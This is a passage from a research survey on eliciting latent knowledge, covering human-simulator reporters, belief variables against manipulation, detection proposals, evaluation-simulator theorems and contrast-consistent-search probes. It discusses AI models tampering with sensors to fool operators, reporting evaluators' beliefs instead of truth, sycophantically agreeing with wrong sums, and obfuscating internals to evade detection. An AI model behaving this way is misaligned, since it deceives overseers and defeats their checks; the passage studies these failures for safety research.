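In the Game of Life example, Christiano and colleagues write the simulator as a short program. It extracts the observations from the predictor's state, passes them to a function that performs human inference, and adds up the probability of the answer. The reporter therefore computes the human's belief, and the predictor doesn't need to have computed it beforehand or to represent any human at all.

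Christiano and colleagues accept that a realistic predictor would already need a good model of human behaviour, and that a reporter might reuse it. They set this possibility aside because a reporter could learn to model people by itself, and they think that case is harder to solve. For a path-specific objective, a human model inside the predictor is more useful than one inside the reporter. The objective needs a human-belief variable that the AI's forecast of its reward depends on, and a variable that exists only in the reporter has no effect on the predictor's forecast of the video.

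Such a belief could still affect what the AI does. ELK is meant to let people use the reporter's answers when they choose between plans. If the reporter is a simulator, a plan scores well when its predicted video would convince a viewer, and Christiano and colleagues note that this brings back the incentive to tamper. In a causal graph, a path then runs from the action through the predicted video and the simulated belief to the plan's score. Christiano and colleagues do not consider holding that belief at a default value.

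The simulated person may also not exist. The simulator computes what someone would believe if shown the video and the list of actions, but the operator on duty may have seen neither. The difference between the simulated person and the real operator grows as designers improve the labels. According to the Alignment Research Center's account of the contest results, the simulator its researchers have in mind imitates the limit of a process in which AI helps humans train another AI, which helps humans train another, and so on. An objective against manipulation depends on what a particular person will believe, however tired or badly informed they are.

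Averaged over many possible videos, the simulator's answers may not match what a person would believe after watching any one of them. Christiano and colleagues describe a harmless-looking feature of the AI's actions that makes tampering far more likely than people would guess. When the feature is present, the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49 percent and a successful defence of the diamond 1 percent, so the diamond looks safe in about half of its forecasts. People would give tampering and a successful defence 1 percent each. Someone who saw the diamond in place would therefore think the two about equally likely, and someone who saw an empty pedestal would rule out both. Over all the forecasts, the simulator gives tampering a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent, while a person would put it at about 50 percent after seeing the diamond and zero after seeing the empty pedestal.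 The 25 percent combines the predictor's knowledge of how often the diamond will appear with a person's interpretation of each appearance.

It also makes the simulator partly detectable. Across the same forecasts, the simulator reports tampering and a successful defence together much less often than would happen by chance, because either one alone explains the picture. Designers could penalise reporters for this pattern, but Christiano and colleagues reply that a reporter could start from the simulator's answers and adjust them until the pattern disappeared.

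ELK objects to a reporter that gives the operator's opinion as the answer to a question about the diamond, not to modeling human belief in itself. Christiano and colleagues treat an AI's ability to predict people's answers to almost any hypothetical question as sufficient evidence that it understands what the question means. An AI that warns people about their mistakes, which they also suggest, would need a model of human belief too. They expect giving these warnings to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and people's judgments, because it must have a clear model of how people draw conclusions.

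In one example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, the viewer is certain not to believe the diamond has gone, but whether it will go is still uncertain. They use the example against a proposal to reward reporters that rely on results the predictor computes early, since a reporter could report "safe" as soon as it had found an argument that people would think the diamond was safe. The example is mildly encouraging for a path-specific objective, because it shows that the predictor can determine the viewer's belief separately from the diamond's location.

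"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" comes closest to a belief variable in a remark about interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. A researcher looking for a neuron that represents the diamond might instead find one that means "human thinks there is a diamond". The paper suggests that the neuron's relationships to other neurons might expose the mistake. For work on manipulation, this neuron would be a better candidate for the belief variable than the simulator, because it is in the predictor and the forecast could depend on it.

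Christiano and colleagues discuss manipulation separately, and they do not expect the kind of ELK they are studying to detect its subtle forms. They imagine a brilliant marketer choosing a ten-second advertisement that leads its viewer, five years later, to devote their time to making paperclips. The viewer can find nothing wrong with their own reasoning. The tentative remedy is to consider many other advertisements the viewer might equally well have seen, and to notice that after nearly all of them the viewer thinks the paperclip plan is bad. This requires predicting what the actual person will think, but it does not hold those views at a default value. Christiano and colleagues decline to assume that the default is safe, because somebody else may be manipulating the person under the default too. A path-specific objective has the same weakness if a thief is manipulating the operator under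 its default action.

### A reporter that reasons for itself

According to *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, the problem with the human simulator is that the reporter works out answers for itself instead of looking them up in the predictor. People misread it as an AI trying to look good to humans. Reasoning like a human is only one way for a reporter to work out its own answers. A reporter could use somewhat different concepts and still answer every question that people can answer. It would then fail on harder questions because it lacked the ability to answer them, whatever its aims.

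The argument starts from a hypothetical AI trained on questions and correct answers, with no predictor involved. Working out the answer seems simpler to learn than predicting what people think, because predicting people requires reasoning as they do and also treating the conclusion as theirs. The post concedes that the more human biases show up in the labels, the more likely the AI is to learn to predict people.

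This is partly a disagreement about words, since the post uses "human simulator" for any AI that reasons very much like a human. But it matters to anyone looking for a belief variable. If a reporter merely reasons like the operator, then "the diamond is safe" is the reporter's own conclusion, and the reporter need not represent it as the operator's belief. A probe trained on the operator's verdicts would still succeed, so its success would not show that the reporter represents what the operator believes.

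The program that Christiano and colleagues wrote for the Game of Life fits either reading, because its inference function works the same way whether or not anyone calls the result a human's belief. An experiment could distinguish the two readings by telling the AI that tonight's operator knows about the memory trick and checking whether the reporter's answer changes. It should change if the reporter represents a particular person's belief, but not if the reporter only reasons like the people who wrote the labels.

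*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* also mentions, but does not pursue, another possible failure, which it calls a special case of a wider difficulty. The predictor may already contain information about what humans think, and this may be easier to translate into answers than the true state of the world. The reporter would then read the operator's belief from the predictor instead of computing it again. An objective against manipulation could use the same representation as this bad reporter, although the post is not about manipulation and does not make this connection.

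### Trying to recognise a simulator by what it contains

If a reporter needs a model of people to simulate a human, designers might prevent the simulation by hiding information about people from the AI, so that it has no ready-made model for the reporter to reuse. Christiano considered this before the ELK report, in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. But the questions and answers used in training provide enough information to infer how people see the world, so a reporter could still learn to simulate them. Christiano also doubted that designers could keep a fixed set of facts hidden from an increasingly sophisticated AI.

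A related idea is to train a second model, an adversary, to extract facts about people from the AI's internal states, and to train the AI so that the adversary fails. A comment on the post points out that the adversary might succeed by learning about people itself, in which case its success would not be evidence of what the AI knows. If designers prevent this by limiting the adversary's time or computing power, the AI may still know a great deal about people in a form the adversary cannot extract.

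Similar ideas returned in early 2022, when the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ELK proposals. It received 197, and gave 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. One group of entries started from the observation that the simulator runs a person's inference, and so ought to resemble other models that predict people. The Alignment Research Center lists three ways to test for this:

- Train another model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, and see how well it does.
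- Measure how much someone would have to change the reporter to make it good at predicting human behaviour.
- Look for structural similarities between the reporter and a model that is known to predict people accurately.

Each test needs a definition of predicting people that differs from answering questions well, since a good reporter also agrees with people in easy cases. Designers could leave questions that people are unsure about out of the training data and use them in the test, or ask for people's own estimates of how unsure they are.

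One entrant aimed for what they called mind-blindness. The designers train a separate human simulator, then train a detector to predict that simulator's activations from the reporter's. They train the reporter to answer correctly while making the detector fail. The entrant argued that a reporter could easily simulate a human without this showing in its answers, and perhaps without it showing in its weights, but that it would be harder to run the simulation on real inputs without leaving traces in its activations.

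Success would leave the reporter without information about the operator's mind, so it could not report that the operator had been fooled. It also could not supply a belief variable, although the predictor could still contain one.

Other entries tried to remove the information that a simulation needs. One proposal compresses the predictor's state so that enough remains to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the video. The Alignment Research Center replied that the compressor might run a human simulator and store only what a person would conclude, which would discard everything that means nothing to people. The Center was not sure such a compressor would be computationally feasible, and it thought the proposal did make things harder for a bad reporter.

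Abram Demski's proposal is the closest of these proposals to what an objective against manipulation would do. Someone picks a question and an answer different from the reporter's, such as "no, the diamond has gone". The procedure makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that leads the reporter to give that answer, then recomputes everything downstream. The reporter answers further questions, and people check whether the new answers make sense together. A direct translator should pass, because changing the part of the state that represents the diamond also changes what follows from it.

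The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that checks one otherwise unimportant part of the predictor's state. While that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If somebody has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded instruction to imagine a different situation, and simulates a human answering questions about that situation. The smallest change to the state that produces a new answer is then a change to this unimportant part, and all the reporter's further answers will be consistent with the new one. Attempts to set a belief variable can fail in the same way, because a change inside a network can produce a set of sensible answers about what the operator believes without changing anything that affects the forecast of what the operator will do.

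### The obfuscated simulator

The Alignment Research Center gives one counterexample to all three tests for resemblance to a model of people. Any reporter has a more complicated version that gives the same answers but is hard to adapt to another task. The Center's extreme example is indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program so that it still works but examining its internal workings is no use. Much simpler scrambling would defeat the concrete proposals in the contest.

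If simulating a human is much simpler and faster than direct translation, a scrambled simulator can still be simpler and faster than the translator. A training procedure that favours simple, fast reporters would then still select the scrambled simulator over the translator. The scrambling can make the reporter perform badly on tests for predicting people, and it can be so hard to undo that learning to predict people from scratch would be easier. A reporter that fails every such test may therefore be either a direct translator or a disguised simulator.

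This argument shows only that a scrambled simulator is possible. It does not show that ordinary training would produce one, and finding one by chance seems very unlikely. However, the contest entries penalise reporters whose model of people is visible, which favours any reporter whose model is hard to see, including scrambled simulators.

Someone who wants to find the operator's belief for a good purpose faces the same uncertainty. The network may contain the belief in a form that a probe cannot read, even if the probe finds no trace of it. The danger is smaller for a researcher who examines a finished network, because nothing in its training favoured a hidden representation over an open one. It grows if designers hold the copy of the belief they find at its default value during training, because further training could then favour networks with other copies they missed. The Alignment Research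 Center makes its argument about reporters and does not extend it to this case.

The designers could still use a simulator from the outside after scrambling. They could run the predictor on the default action, pass the result to the reporter, and read off what a person would conclude from the default video. This would give them a belief if shown, under the default action, without having to understand how the reporter works. But they would have to be sure that the reporter was a simulator. If it was a direct translator, it would give the diamond's location. If the designers held that answer at its default value, they would score every plan as if the diamond were wherever the default action would have left it, and the AI would gain nothing by guarding the diamond.

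### Asking why the diamond appears

In November 2022, Christiano described a different approach in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The designers collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there, and look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, of why the predictor forecasts that the diamond will stay in place. They then test whether the same explanation still applies for each new plan, without trying to recognise a simulator.

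Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect-looking fake between two frames of the video. Normally the diamond looks the same in both frames because light is reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms, but here it looks the same because somebody built the fake to match. The reason the picture stays the same has changed, so the test should flag the plan whether or not a human could have noticed the swap.

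The method needs a precise definition of an explanation, which the Alignment Research Center was still working on. It also needs a way to find explanations in a large network, which the Center thought might well be impossible. The Center suggested first trying the idea on language models, in cases where the same output can have two causes. For example, a character in a story may give a wrong answer because the model does not know the right one, or because the model represents the character as ignorant or lying. A method that could separate these causes would show when a model's output depended on somebody else's belief instead of its own knowledge. Designers would still have to find a value for that belief, and a way to replace it, before they could use the belief in a path-specific objective.

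## The evaluator's belief as a variable in a causal model

In the diamond vault example, the reporter runs a program, the human simulator, that works out a person's opinion. Friedl and colleagues restate ELK so that this opinion is a node in a causal graph, with causes and effects. They use causal influence diagrams, as Farquhar, Carey and Everitt did to define path-specific objectives, so the belief variables in the two problems can be compared in the same notation.

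A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Chance nodes represent facts about the environment, decision nodes represent the AI's choices, and utility nodes represent the reward. The arrows into a decision node show what the AI observes before it chooses.

### An engineer who marks code

In one of their examples, an AI learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. The diagram has four nodes:

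- *Y*: whether the code is correct
- *E*: the engineer's verdict on the code
- *D*: the AI's answer
- *U*: the reward, which is 1 if *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise.

A variable is observable for a person if an arrow runs directly from it to their decision, and latent otherwise. When the code is simple, the engineer can see whether it works, so there is an arrow from *Y* to *E* and the verdict is right. When the code hides a subtle fault, that arrow is missing, so correctness is latent and the engineer has to guess the verdict from whatever else they can see.

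Better instruments can make a latent variable observable. Astronomers had inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. When a variable is latent for two parties with the same data, one of them can still be much better at inferring it. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that shares its raw laser measurements with a human operator. The drone can infer the shapes of nearby objects from these measurements, but the operator can't interpret them.

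### Truthful, honest and simulating answers

An answer is truthful if *D* = *Y*. It is honest if it is the value of *Y* that the AI considers most probable:

*D* = the *y* that maximises P_A(*Y* = *y* | what the AI observes),

where P_A is the probability according to the AI's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99 percent accuracy will occasionally repeat a mistaken call, which is honest but not truthful. Another referee wrongly thinks the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules their accurate calls. This referee is honest and untruthful too, because of a bad model instead of bad information.

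Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for an AI whose observations determine the answer and whose model of the world is accurate enough. This result may seem to justify training for honesty by rewarding true answers.

An evaluation simulator is an AI that answers with the evaluator's best guess. Friedl and colleagues present it as their version of the human simulator, though the evaluator need not be a person and could be an automatic test. The original human simulator computes what a person would believe if shown the evidence. In their version, *E* is the verdict that the engineer in the AI's environment actually reaches from what the engineer sees. An objective against manipulation needs this kind of actual belief.

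However, their formula for *E* gives the engineer correct probabilities about the world, so the engineer makes mistakes only because of missing information. Friedl and colleagues call this assumption overly optimistic and suggest giving the evaluator a separate model that may be mistaken.

### What happens when the evaluator errs

Theorem 5.1 is about evaluators who make learnable mistakes. A mistake is learnable if, in some training situation, the AI's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth.

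Suppose the engineer tends to overlook a fault that appears only after a program has run for weeks, and the AI sees code that probably has this fault. To use invented numbers, the AI estimates a 10 percent chance that the code is correct and an 80 percent chance that the engineer will approve it. The expected reward is 0.8 for answering "correct" and 0.2 for answering "incorrect", so the AI maximizes its expected reward by answering "correct".

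More generally, the theorem states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. An agent is robustly capable if it chooses a policy with the highest expected reward under every change to its environment that the definition covers. An honest policy does not have the highest expected reward when the evaluator makes such mistakes.

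Random mistakes are less harmful. If the engineer misjudges 10 percent of all code at random, the chance of approval in the same case is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18,

so "incorrect" is the best guess about both the code and the verdict. A predictable bias also does no harm under this definition if it is too weak to change which verdict is most likely.

The theorem depends heavily on the agent being optimal. If the long-running fault appears in one training example in a thousand, honesty lowers the average reward by only 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 per answer. An AI whose training stopped slightly short of the optimum could still be honest. This fits the view of Christiano and colleagues that labelling mistakes are the smaller problem.

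Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. As with the two reporters in the vault, training cannot distinguish the goal of giving the true answer from the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. The two goals lead to different answers once the AI meets code whose fault the engineer misses. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may therefore produce an evaluation simulator, which would remain competent in the new situation but pursue the wrong goal. Friedl and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation.

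Theorem 5.2 rules out only certainty, although Friedl and colleagues describe it as an impossibility theorem. It gives no probability that training will produce a simulator. It also doesn't apply to a strategy that can favour honest agents, for example by examining the network's internal workings, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as a source of feedback.

### When a capable AI must represent the verdict

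An AI that gives the engineer's verdict as its answer presumably has some representation of that verdict. Friedl and colleagues support this step with a theorem from Richens and Everitt (2024). *Robust agents learn causal world models* proves that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition that an agent can keep its reward high despite disturbances only if it has learned what affects the reward, what affects those things, and so on back through the graph.

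The proof works by watching where the agent changes its mind. Suppose an outsider wants to find out how likely the AI thinks the engineer is to approve the faulty code. The outsider tells the AI that with probability *q* the engineer will judge the code as usual, and that otherwise somebody will force the verdict to be "incorrect". If *p* is the usual chance of approval, the chance of approval is now *qp*. An optimal AI says "correct" while *qp* is above one half and switches its answer at

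*q* = 1 / (2*p*).

If it switches at *q* = 0.625, then *p* = 0.8. Richens and Everitt show that asking enough questions of this kind recovers the whole graph upstream of the reward and all its probabilities, even for variables the agent never observes.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must do well after interventions on any variable in the environment, and after random mixtures of them, when someone tells it what has changed.
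- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment. If one answer were always best, the agent would have no need of a model.
- The agent's decision must not affect anything upstream of its reward.
- A few finely balanced environments are exceptions, such as one in which a variable changes how much the reward varies but not its average.

If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible reward, the model recovered from it is only approximate. For small shortfalls, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the recovered model may omit weak causal links.

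Under these conditions, a robustly capable AI must have learned how the engineer reaches a verdict, because the verdict directly affects its reward. But if the engineer judges code only by reading it, whether the code works may have no effect on the verdict or the reward. In that case, Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't imply that the AI represents correctness. The theorem therefore gives better support for expecting a representation of the evaluator's opinion than for expecting one of the truth. Friedl and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

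The requirement to cope with changes to the evaluator is demanding. An AI whose only evaluator has always been right could do well in training without distinguishing "the engineer approves the code" from "the code is correct", but it would need to distinguish them to do well after being told that the current engineer was a novice or had orders to approve everything.

"Learned" also means only that the agent's policy is, in Richens and Everitt's wording, "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, so somebody with unlimited access to its decisions could reconstruct one. We can infer the figure of 0.8 from the decisions of the AI that switches at *q* = 0.625, but its network might contain no separate set of activations that represents the verdict. A path-specific objective needs more than a model that can be reconstructed from decisions, because it has to replace the verdict's value while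 leaving everything else alone.

Friedl and colleagues' framework does not settle the matter either, because *E* is in the AI's model only by their assumption that the model shares its variables with the real environment. They make this assumption to set aside what Christiano and colleagues call ontology mismatch, in which an AI divides the world up differently from people. An AI might track hundreds of cues about how engineers react to code without any single variable for the verdict. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about a variable that matches nothing in the AI's model.

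Experiments can find separate variables inside a network, which the theorem cannot do. Richens and Everitt mention a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its activations, and when they changed that representation, the network's predicted moves changed to match. This worked even for boards that could not have come up in training. A comparable experiment on a belief variable would change the represented verdict and check whether the AI's forecast of its reward also changed.

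### When the AI's answer can change the verdict

In the coding diagram, no arrow runs from the AI's answer to the engineer's verdict. The simulator gains by predicting the verdict but cannot change it, so by the graphical test it has no control incentive over *E*. A path-specific objective that held *E* at its default value would have no effect, because the verdict is the same whatever the AI answers.

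Manipulation becomes possible if the engineer reads the AI's answer, along with an explanation, before reaching a verdict. There is now an arrow from *D* to *E*, and the AI could earn more by writing a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer. The node still stands for the same engineer's verdict on the same code, but the AI needs to know more about it. To simulate the verdict in the original diagram, it needs only

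P(*E* | code).

To compare the effects of different answers, it needs

P(*E* | code, do(*D* = *d*))

for each answer *d* it might give. A path-specific objective needs this second quantity, at least for the default answer. An AI trained with an engineer who never saw its answers might know the first and have no idea of the second.

Richens and Everitt's proof excludes this case, since the AI's decision would affect something upstream of its reward. They expected the result to hold here too, because the restriction mostly simplifies the proof. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved that agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model even when their actions affect the environment. They also applied the result to sequences of decisions in an environment that the agent only partly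 observes.

This extension is encouraging for the search for a belief variable, though Friedl and colleagues describe it as a partial generalisation. The algorithm in an earlier paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), recovers the probabilities for every chance node except those that the decision affects directly. If the AI speaks to the engineer, and the diagram has an arrow straight from the AI's words to the engineer's belief, that belief is one of the exceptions. If the AI instead alters a screen that the engineer watches, the screen is the exception, and the algorithm can recover how the belief depends on it. Whether the algorithm covers the belief can therefore depend on how detailed the diagram is.

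The agent's planning horizon matters too. *General agents contain world models* proves that an optimal myopic agent, which considers only the immediate result of an action, need not learn how its actions change the state of the environment. An AI that picks each answer for its immediate reward may not need to represent how its answers affect the engineer's opinions over the following week.

The vault example involves both kinds of decision. The AI's plan can change what the camera shows and therefore what the operator believes, while the reporter's answer about a finished plan may come too late to change anything. The same node for the operator's belief could appear in the diagrams for both decisions. But a model of that belief learned for the reporter's answer could be used for the AI's plan only if it also represented how the camera footage affects the operator.

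### Using a model of the evaluator's beliefs to correct feedback

Developers can also model an evaluator's beliefs to interpret the evaluator's feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers believed it had grasped the ball. If developers knew what the viewers believed, they could treat the feedback as evidence that people like grasping, and avoid rewarding the hand for hovering in front of the ball.

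In the formal version, people judge behaviour by a set of features. A list λ(ξ) gives the extent to which each feature is really present in a stretch of behaviour ξ, and a list *R* gives how much the person likes each one. The true value of the behaviour is

*G*(ξ) = λ(ξ) · *R*,

which multiplies each feature's strength by its worth and adds up the results. The evaluator doesn't see λ(ξ). They see an observation *o*, such as a video, and form beliefs ε(*o*) about how strongly each feature is present. Their feedback is

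*G*_O(*o*) = ε(*o*) · *R*.

Developers who know λ and ε can use the feedback to work out *R*, or at least enough of it to calculate *G*.

In a simple case, programs have two features, "does the job", worth 2, and "leaks passwords", worth −5. An evaluator sees a program that has both but misses the leak. Their beliefs are (1, 0), so their feedback is 2, although the program's true value is 2 − 5 = −3. If the evaluator never believes that any program leaks, the feedback contains no information about how bad leaking is, and developers can't correct the feedback. But if the evaluator also sees a program that does the job and has an obvious leak, they give it −3. The developers can then work out that leaking is worth −5 and apply this to the program whose leak went unnoticed.

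Lang and Forré's main result concerns when such a correction is possible. In particular, the feedback determines the true value of all behaviour if the evaluator's beliefs linearly cover the combinations of features that can occur. If λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of the beliefs ε(*o*₁), ε(*o*₂) and so on, then *G*(ξ) is the same weighted sum of the feedback on those observations. The beliefs need not be accurate, because an evaluator who wrongly thought a harmless program leaked would reveal as much about how bad they consider leaks to be as one who was right.

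Earlier work by Lang and others represented a belief as a probability distribution over everything that might have happened in the environment. Lang and Forré use features instead because they think such a distribution is unrealistic for people and impractical to write down. Nobody has a complete list of the features a person uses, so Lang and Forré prove that developers can substitute a different model if its features translate linearly into the person's, in a way that fits the person's beliefs about the observations, and if the feedback is enough to determine all values within that model.

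Lang and Forré suggest building such a substitute from a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI whose internal representations may already contain suitable features. To make it represent the evaluator's beliefs, developers could prompt it, train it further, or use an earlier checkpoint. The linear translation resembles how sparse autoencoders turn a language model's activations into features that people can interpret. They call the proposal preliminary and report no experiments.

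If the correction worked, an AI would gain nothing by making the evaluator believe it had grasped the ball, because the developers would reward it only for grasping. Unlike a path-specific objective, the correction doesn't require anyone to know what the evaluator would have believed by default. But the developers still need λ(ξ), the features actually present. To penalise the hidden leak, they must know that the program leaks, and ELK exists because developers often lack this kind of knowledge.

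### Telling a model who will evaluate it

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI itself a description of its evaluator. Each training prompt includes a label describing how the feedback for that example works, including its flaws. After training, the label describes a better evaluator than any used in training. Harris and colleagues present this as a way to elicit latent knowledge. They hope the model will use what it knows about good evaluation to work out what the better evaluator would want.

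In one experiment, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on political answers written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with each answer labeled by viewpoint. The model was then tested with the label "UNBIASED" on 1,350 new pairs of prompts that asked about the same topic from opposing sides, and another AI judged whether it had treated both sides equally.

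In the other experiment, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. Correcting a wrong sum earned a reward of 1, and agreeing with a wrong sum earned *s*, which varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The label expressed *s* as a "suggestibility level" between 33 and 100 percent, and was set to 0 percent at test time.

| Training | Political pairs treated even-handedly | Sums on which the model wrongly agreed | Accuracy on sums |
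|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |
| None (original model) | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |

About half the users' sums were wrong, and the original model agreed with nearly all of them. Correct labels more than halved agreement with wrong sums on average, but the model learned to follow the label in only six of the nine training runs and kept agreeing with users in the other three. In the political experiment, correct labels undid only part of the harm from the one-sided training data, and the original model remained the most even-handed. The judge came from the same model family as the model that wrote the training answers, so Harris and colleagues are cautious about the size of the improvement.

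The arithmetic task was fairly favourable to the method. When the label was below 67 percent, correcting a wrong sum earned more than agreeing with it, so the model had already been trained to be accurate for stricter evaluators. Without a label, agreeing with a wrong sum and correcting it both earned 1 on average, so the unlabelled model had little incentive to improve.

When Harris and colleagues raised the suggestibility level in the label at test time, the model trained with correct labels agreed with more wrong sums. Its answers therefore depended on a description of the evaluator as well as on the sum. This does not show that the model has a variable for the evaluator's belief, because the label describes how the evaluator rewards agreement, not what the evaluator thinks the sum is. A model could learn to agree whenever the suggestibility level is high without representing anyone's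 belief.

Harris and colleagues also suggest that a model might use the label to guess which real evaluator it faces. It might then discount a description of an evaluator who is better than any real one. They expect models to take such descriptions seriously to some extent, but say they are uncertain.

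## Alice and the film reviews: probes that find a character's opinion

Researchers can use probes to search a model's activations for a representation of what somebody thinks. One well-known set of probes seemed to find the opinion of a character called Alice, although the research aimed to find out, without using human labels, what a language model knows.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), that relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It does not use human labels, which may contain mistakes.

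The method has four steps:

1. Take a yes-or-no question and write it out with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (*x*⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (*x*⁻). The two texts form a contrast pair.
2. Run the language model on both texts and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Without this normalisation, the easiest difference for a probe to find would be the last word.
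4. Train a linear probe *p* that turns each text's activations into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true.

The training minimises a loss, which for each pair is

[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term, for confidence, rewards the probe for giving one of the two texts a probability near zero. The probe's answer to a question *q* is then the average

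*p̃*(*q*) = ½[*p*(*x*⁺) + 1 − *p*(*x*⁻)],

where a value above 0.5 should mean "yes". The loss does not settle which side means "yes", because a probe that calls every truth false and every falsehood true is just as consistent. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test questions.

They hoped that few features of a language model other than its knowledge would be consistent in this way. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on correct labels. In another test, Burns and colleagues put a list of wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS on the same model was right 83.8 percent of the time. CCS seemed to detect what the model knew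 even when its answers were wrong, but the false answers may not have been what lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy, because a list of correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way.

Another result suggested that consistency might matter less than they had hoped. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, and does not use consistency. Applied to the differences between paired activations, it was still right 70.1 percent of the time.

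### Any set of answers can have zero loss

A year later, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss does not single out knowledge. Their first theorem concerns any rule *h* that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. The rule could depend on the truth, on somebody's opinion or on the toss of a coin. The probe defined by

*p*(*x*⁺) = *h*(*q*) and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*(*q*)

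has a loss of zero, the lowest possible, and its answer to each question is *h*(*q*).

The following example uses four questions and a coin that came up tails, tails, heads, heads, with heads counting as "yes".

| Question | True answer | Coin, *h* | *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0 − 0)² = 0 | 0 |
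| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0 − 0)² = 0 | 0 |
| Is grass green? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1 − 1)² = 0 | 0 |

The coin gives the correct answer to two of the four questions, and its probe has the same loss as a probe that answers all four correctly. Four yes-or-no questions can be answered in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and each way has a probe with zero loss.

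The second theorem extends this to probes that are unsure. For any probe *p* with answers *f*(*q*), and any other set of answers *g*(*q*), there is a probe that gives the answers *g* and has exactly the same loss as *p*. It replaces *p*(*x*⁺) and *p*(*x*⁻) with 1 − *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻) on each question where *f* and *g* disagree. For example, if a probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability of 0.2, its answer is "yes", with *p̃* = 0.85. The changed probe gives 0.1 and 0.8, and its answer is "no", with *p̃* = 0.15. In both cases the sum of the two probabilities is 0.1 away from 1, and the more confident one is 0.1 away from certainty, so the loss is the same. The theorem uses a corrected confidence term that treats probabilities near 1 the same as probabilities near 0, which the original term did not.

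These theorems show that the misleading probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them. Still, if CCS finds knowledge, the reason must be something about the activations or the training, because the loss gives no reason to expect it.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS probes on Meta's Llama-2-7b with either the confidence or the consistency term removed. On five datasets where the full method worked well, probes trained for confidence alone were right 81 to 100 percent of the time, while probes trained for consistency alone were right only 60 to 70 percent of the time. The confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. This suggests that CCS tends to find whatever differs most prominently between the two texts of a pair, which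 in a clean dataset is often whether they are true.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when something else is more prominent. They used the language models T5-11B, T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions) and the larger Chinchilla-70B. The questions came from datasets of film reviews, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and short texts to sort by topic. Besides CCS and PCA, they tried k-means, which sorts the differences between paired activations into two clusters. They fitted each method 50 times with different random starting points.

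In the first experiment, Chinchilla read film reviews followed by the word "positive" or "negative". Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. All three methods had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but with the added words they did no better than chance. PCA and k-means separated the prompts by the added word instead. The CCS probes split into groups, and a substantial number of them identified the added word every time.

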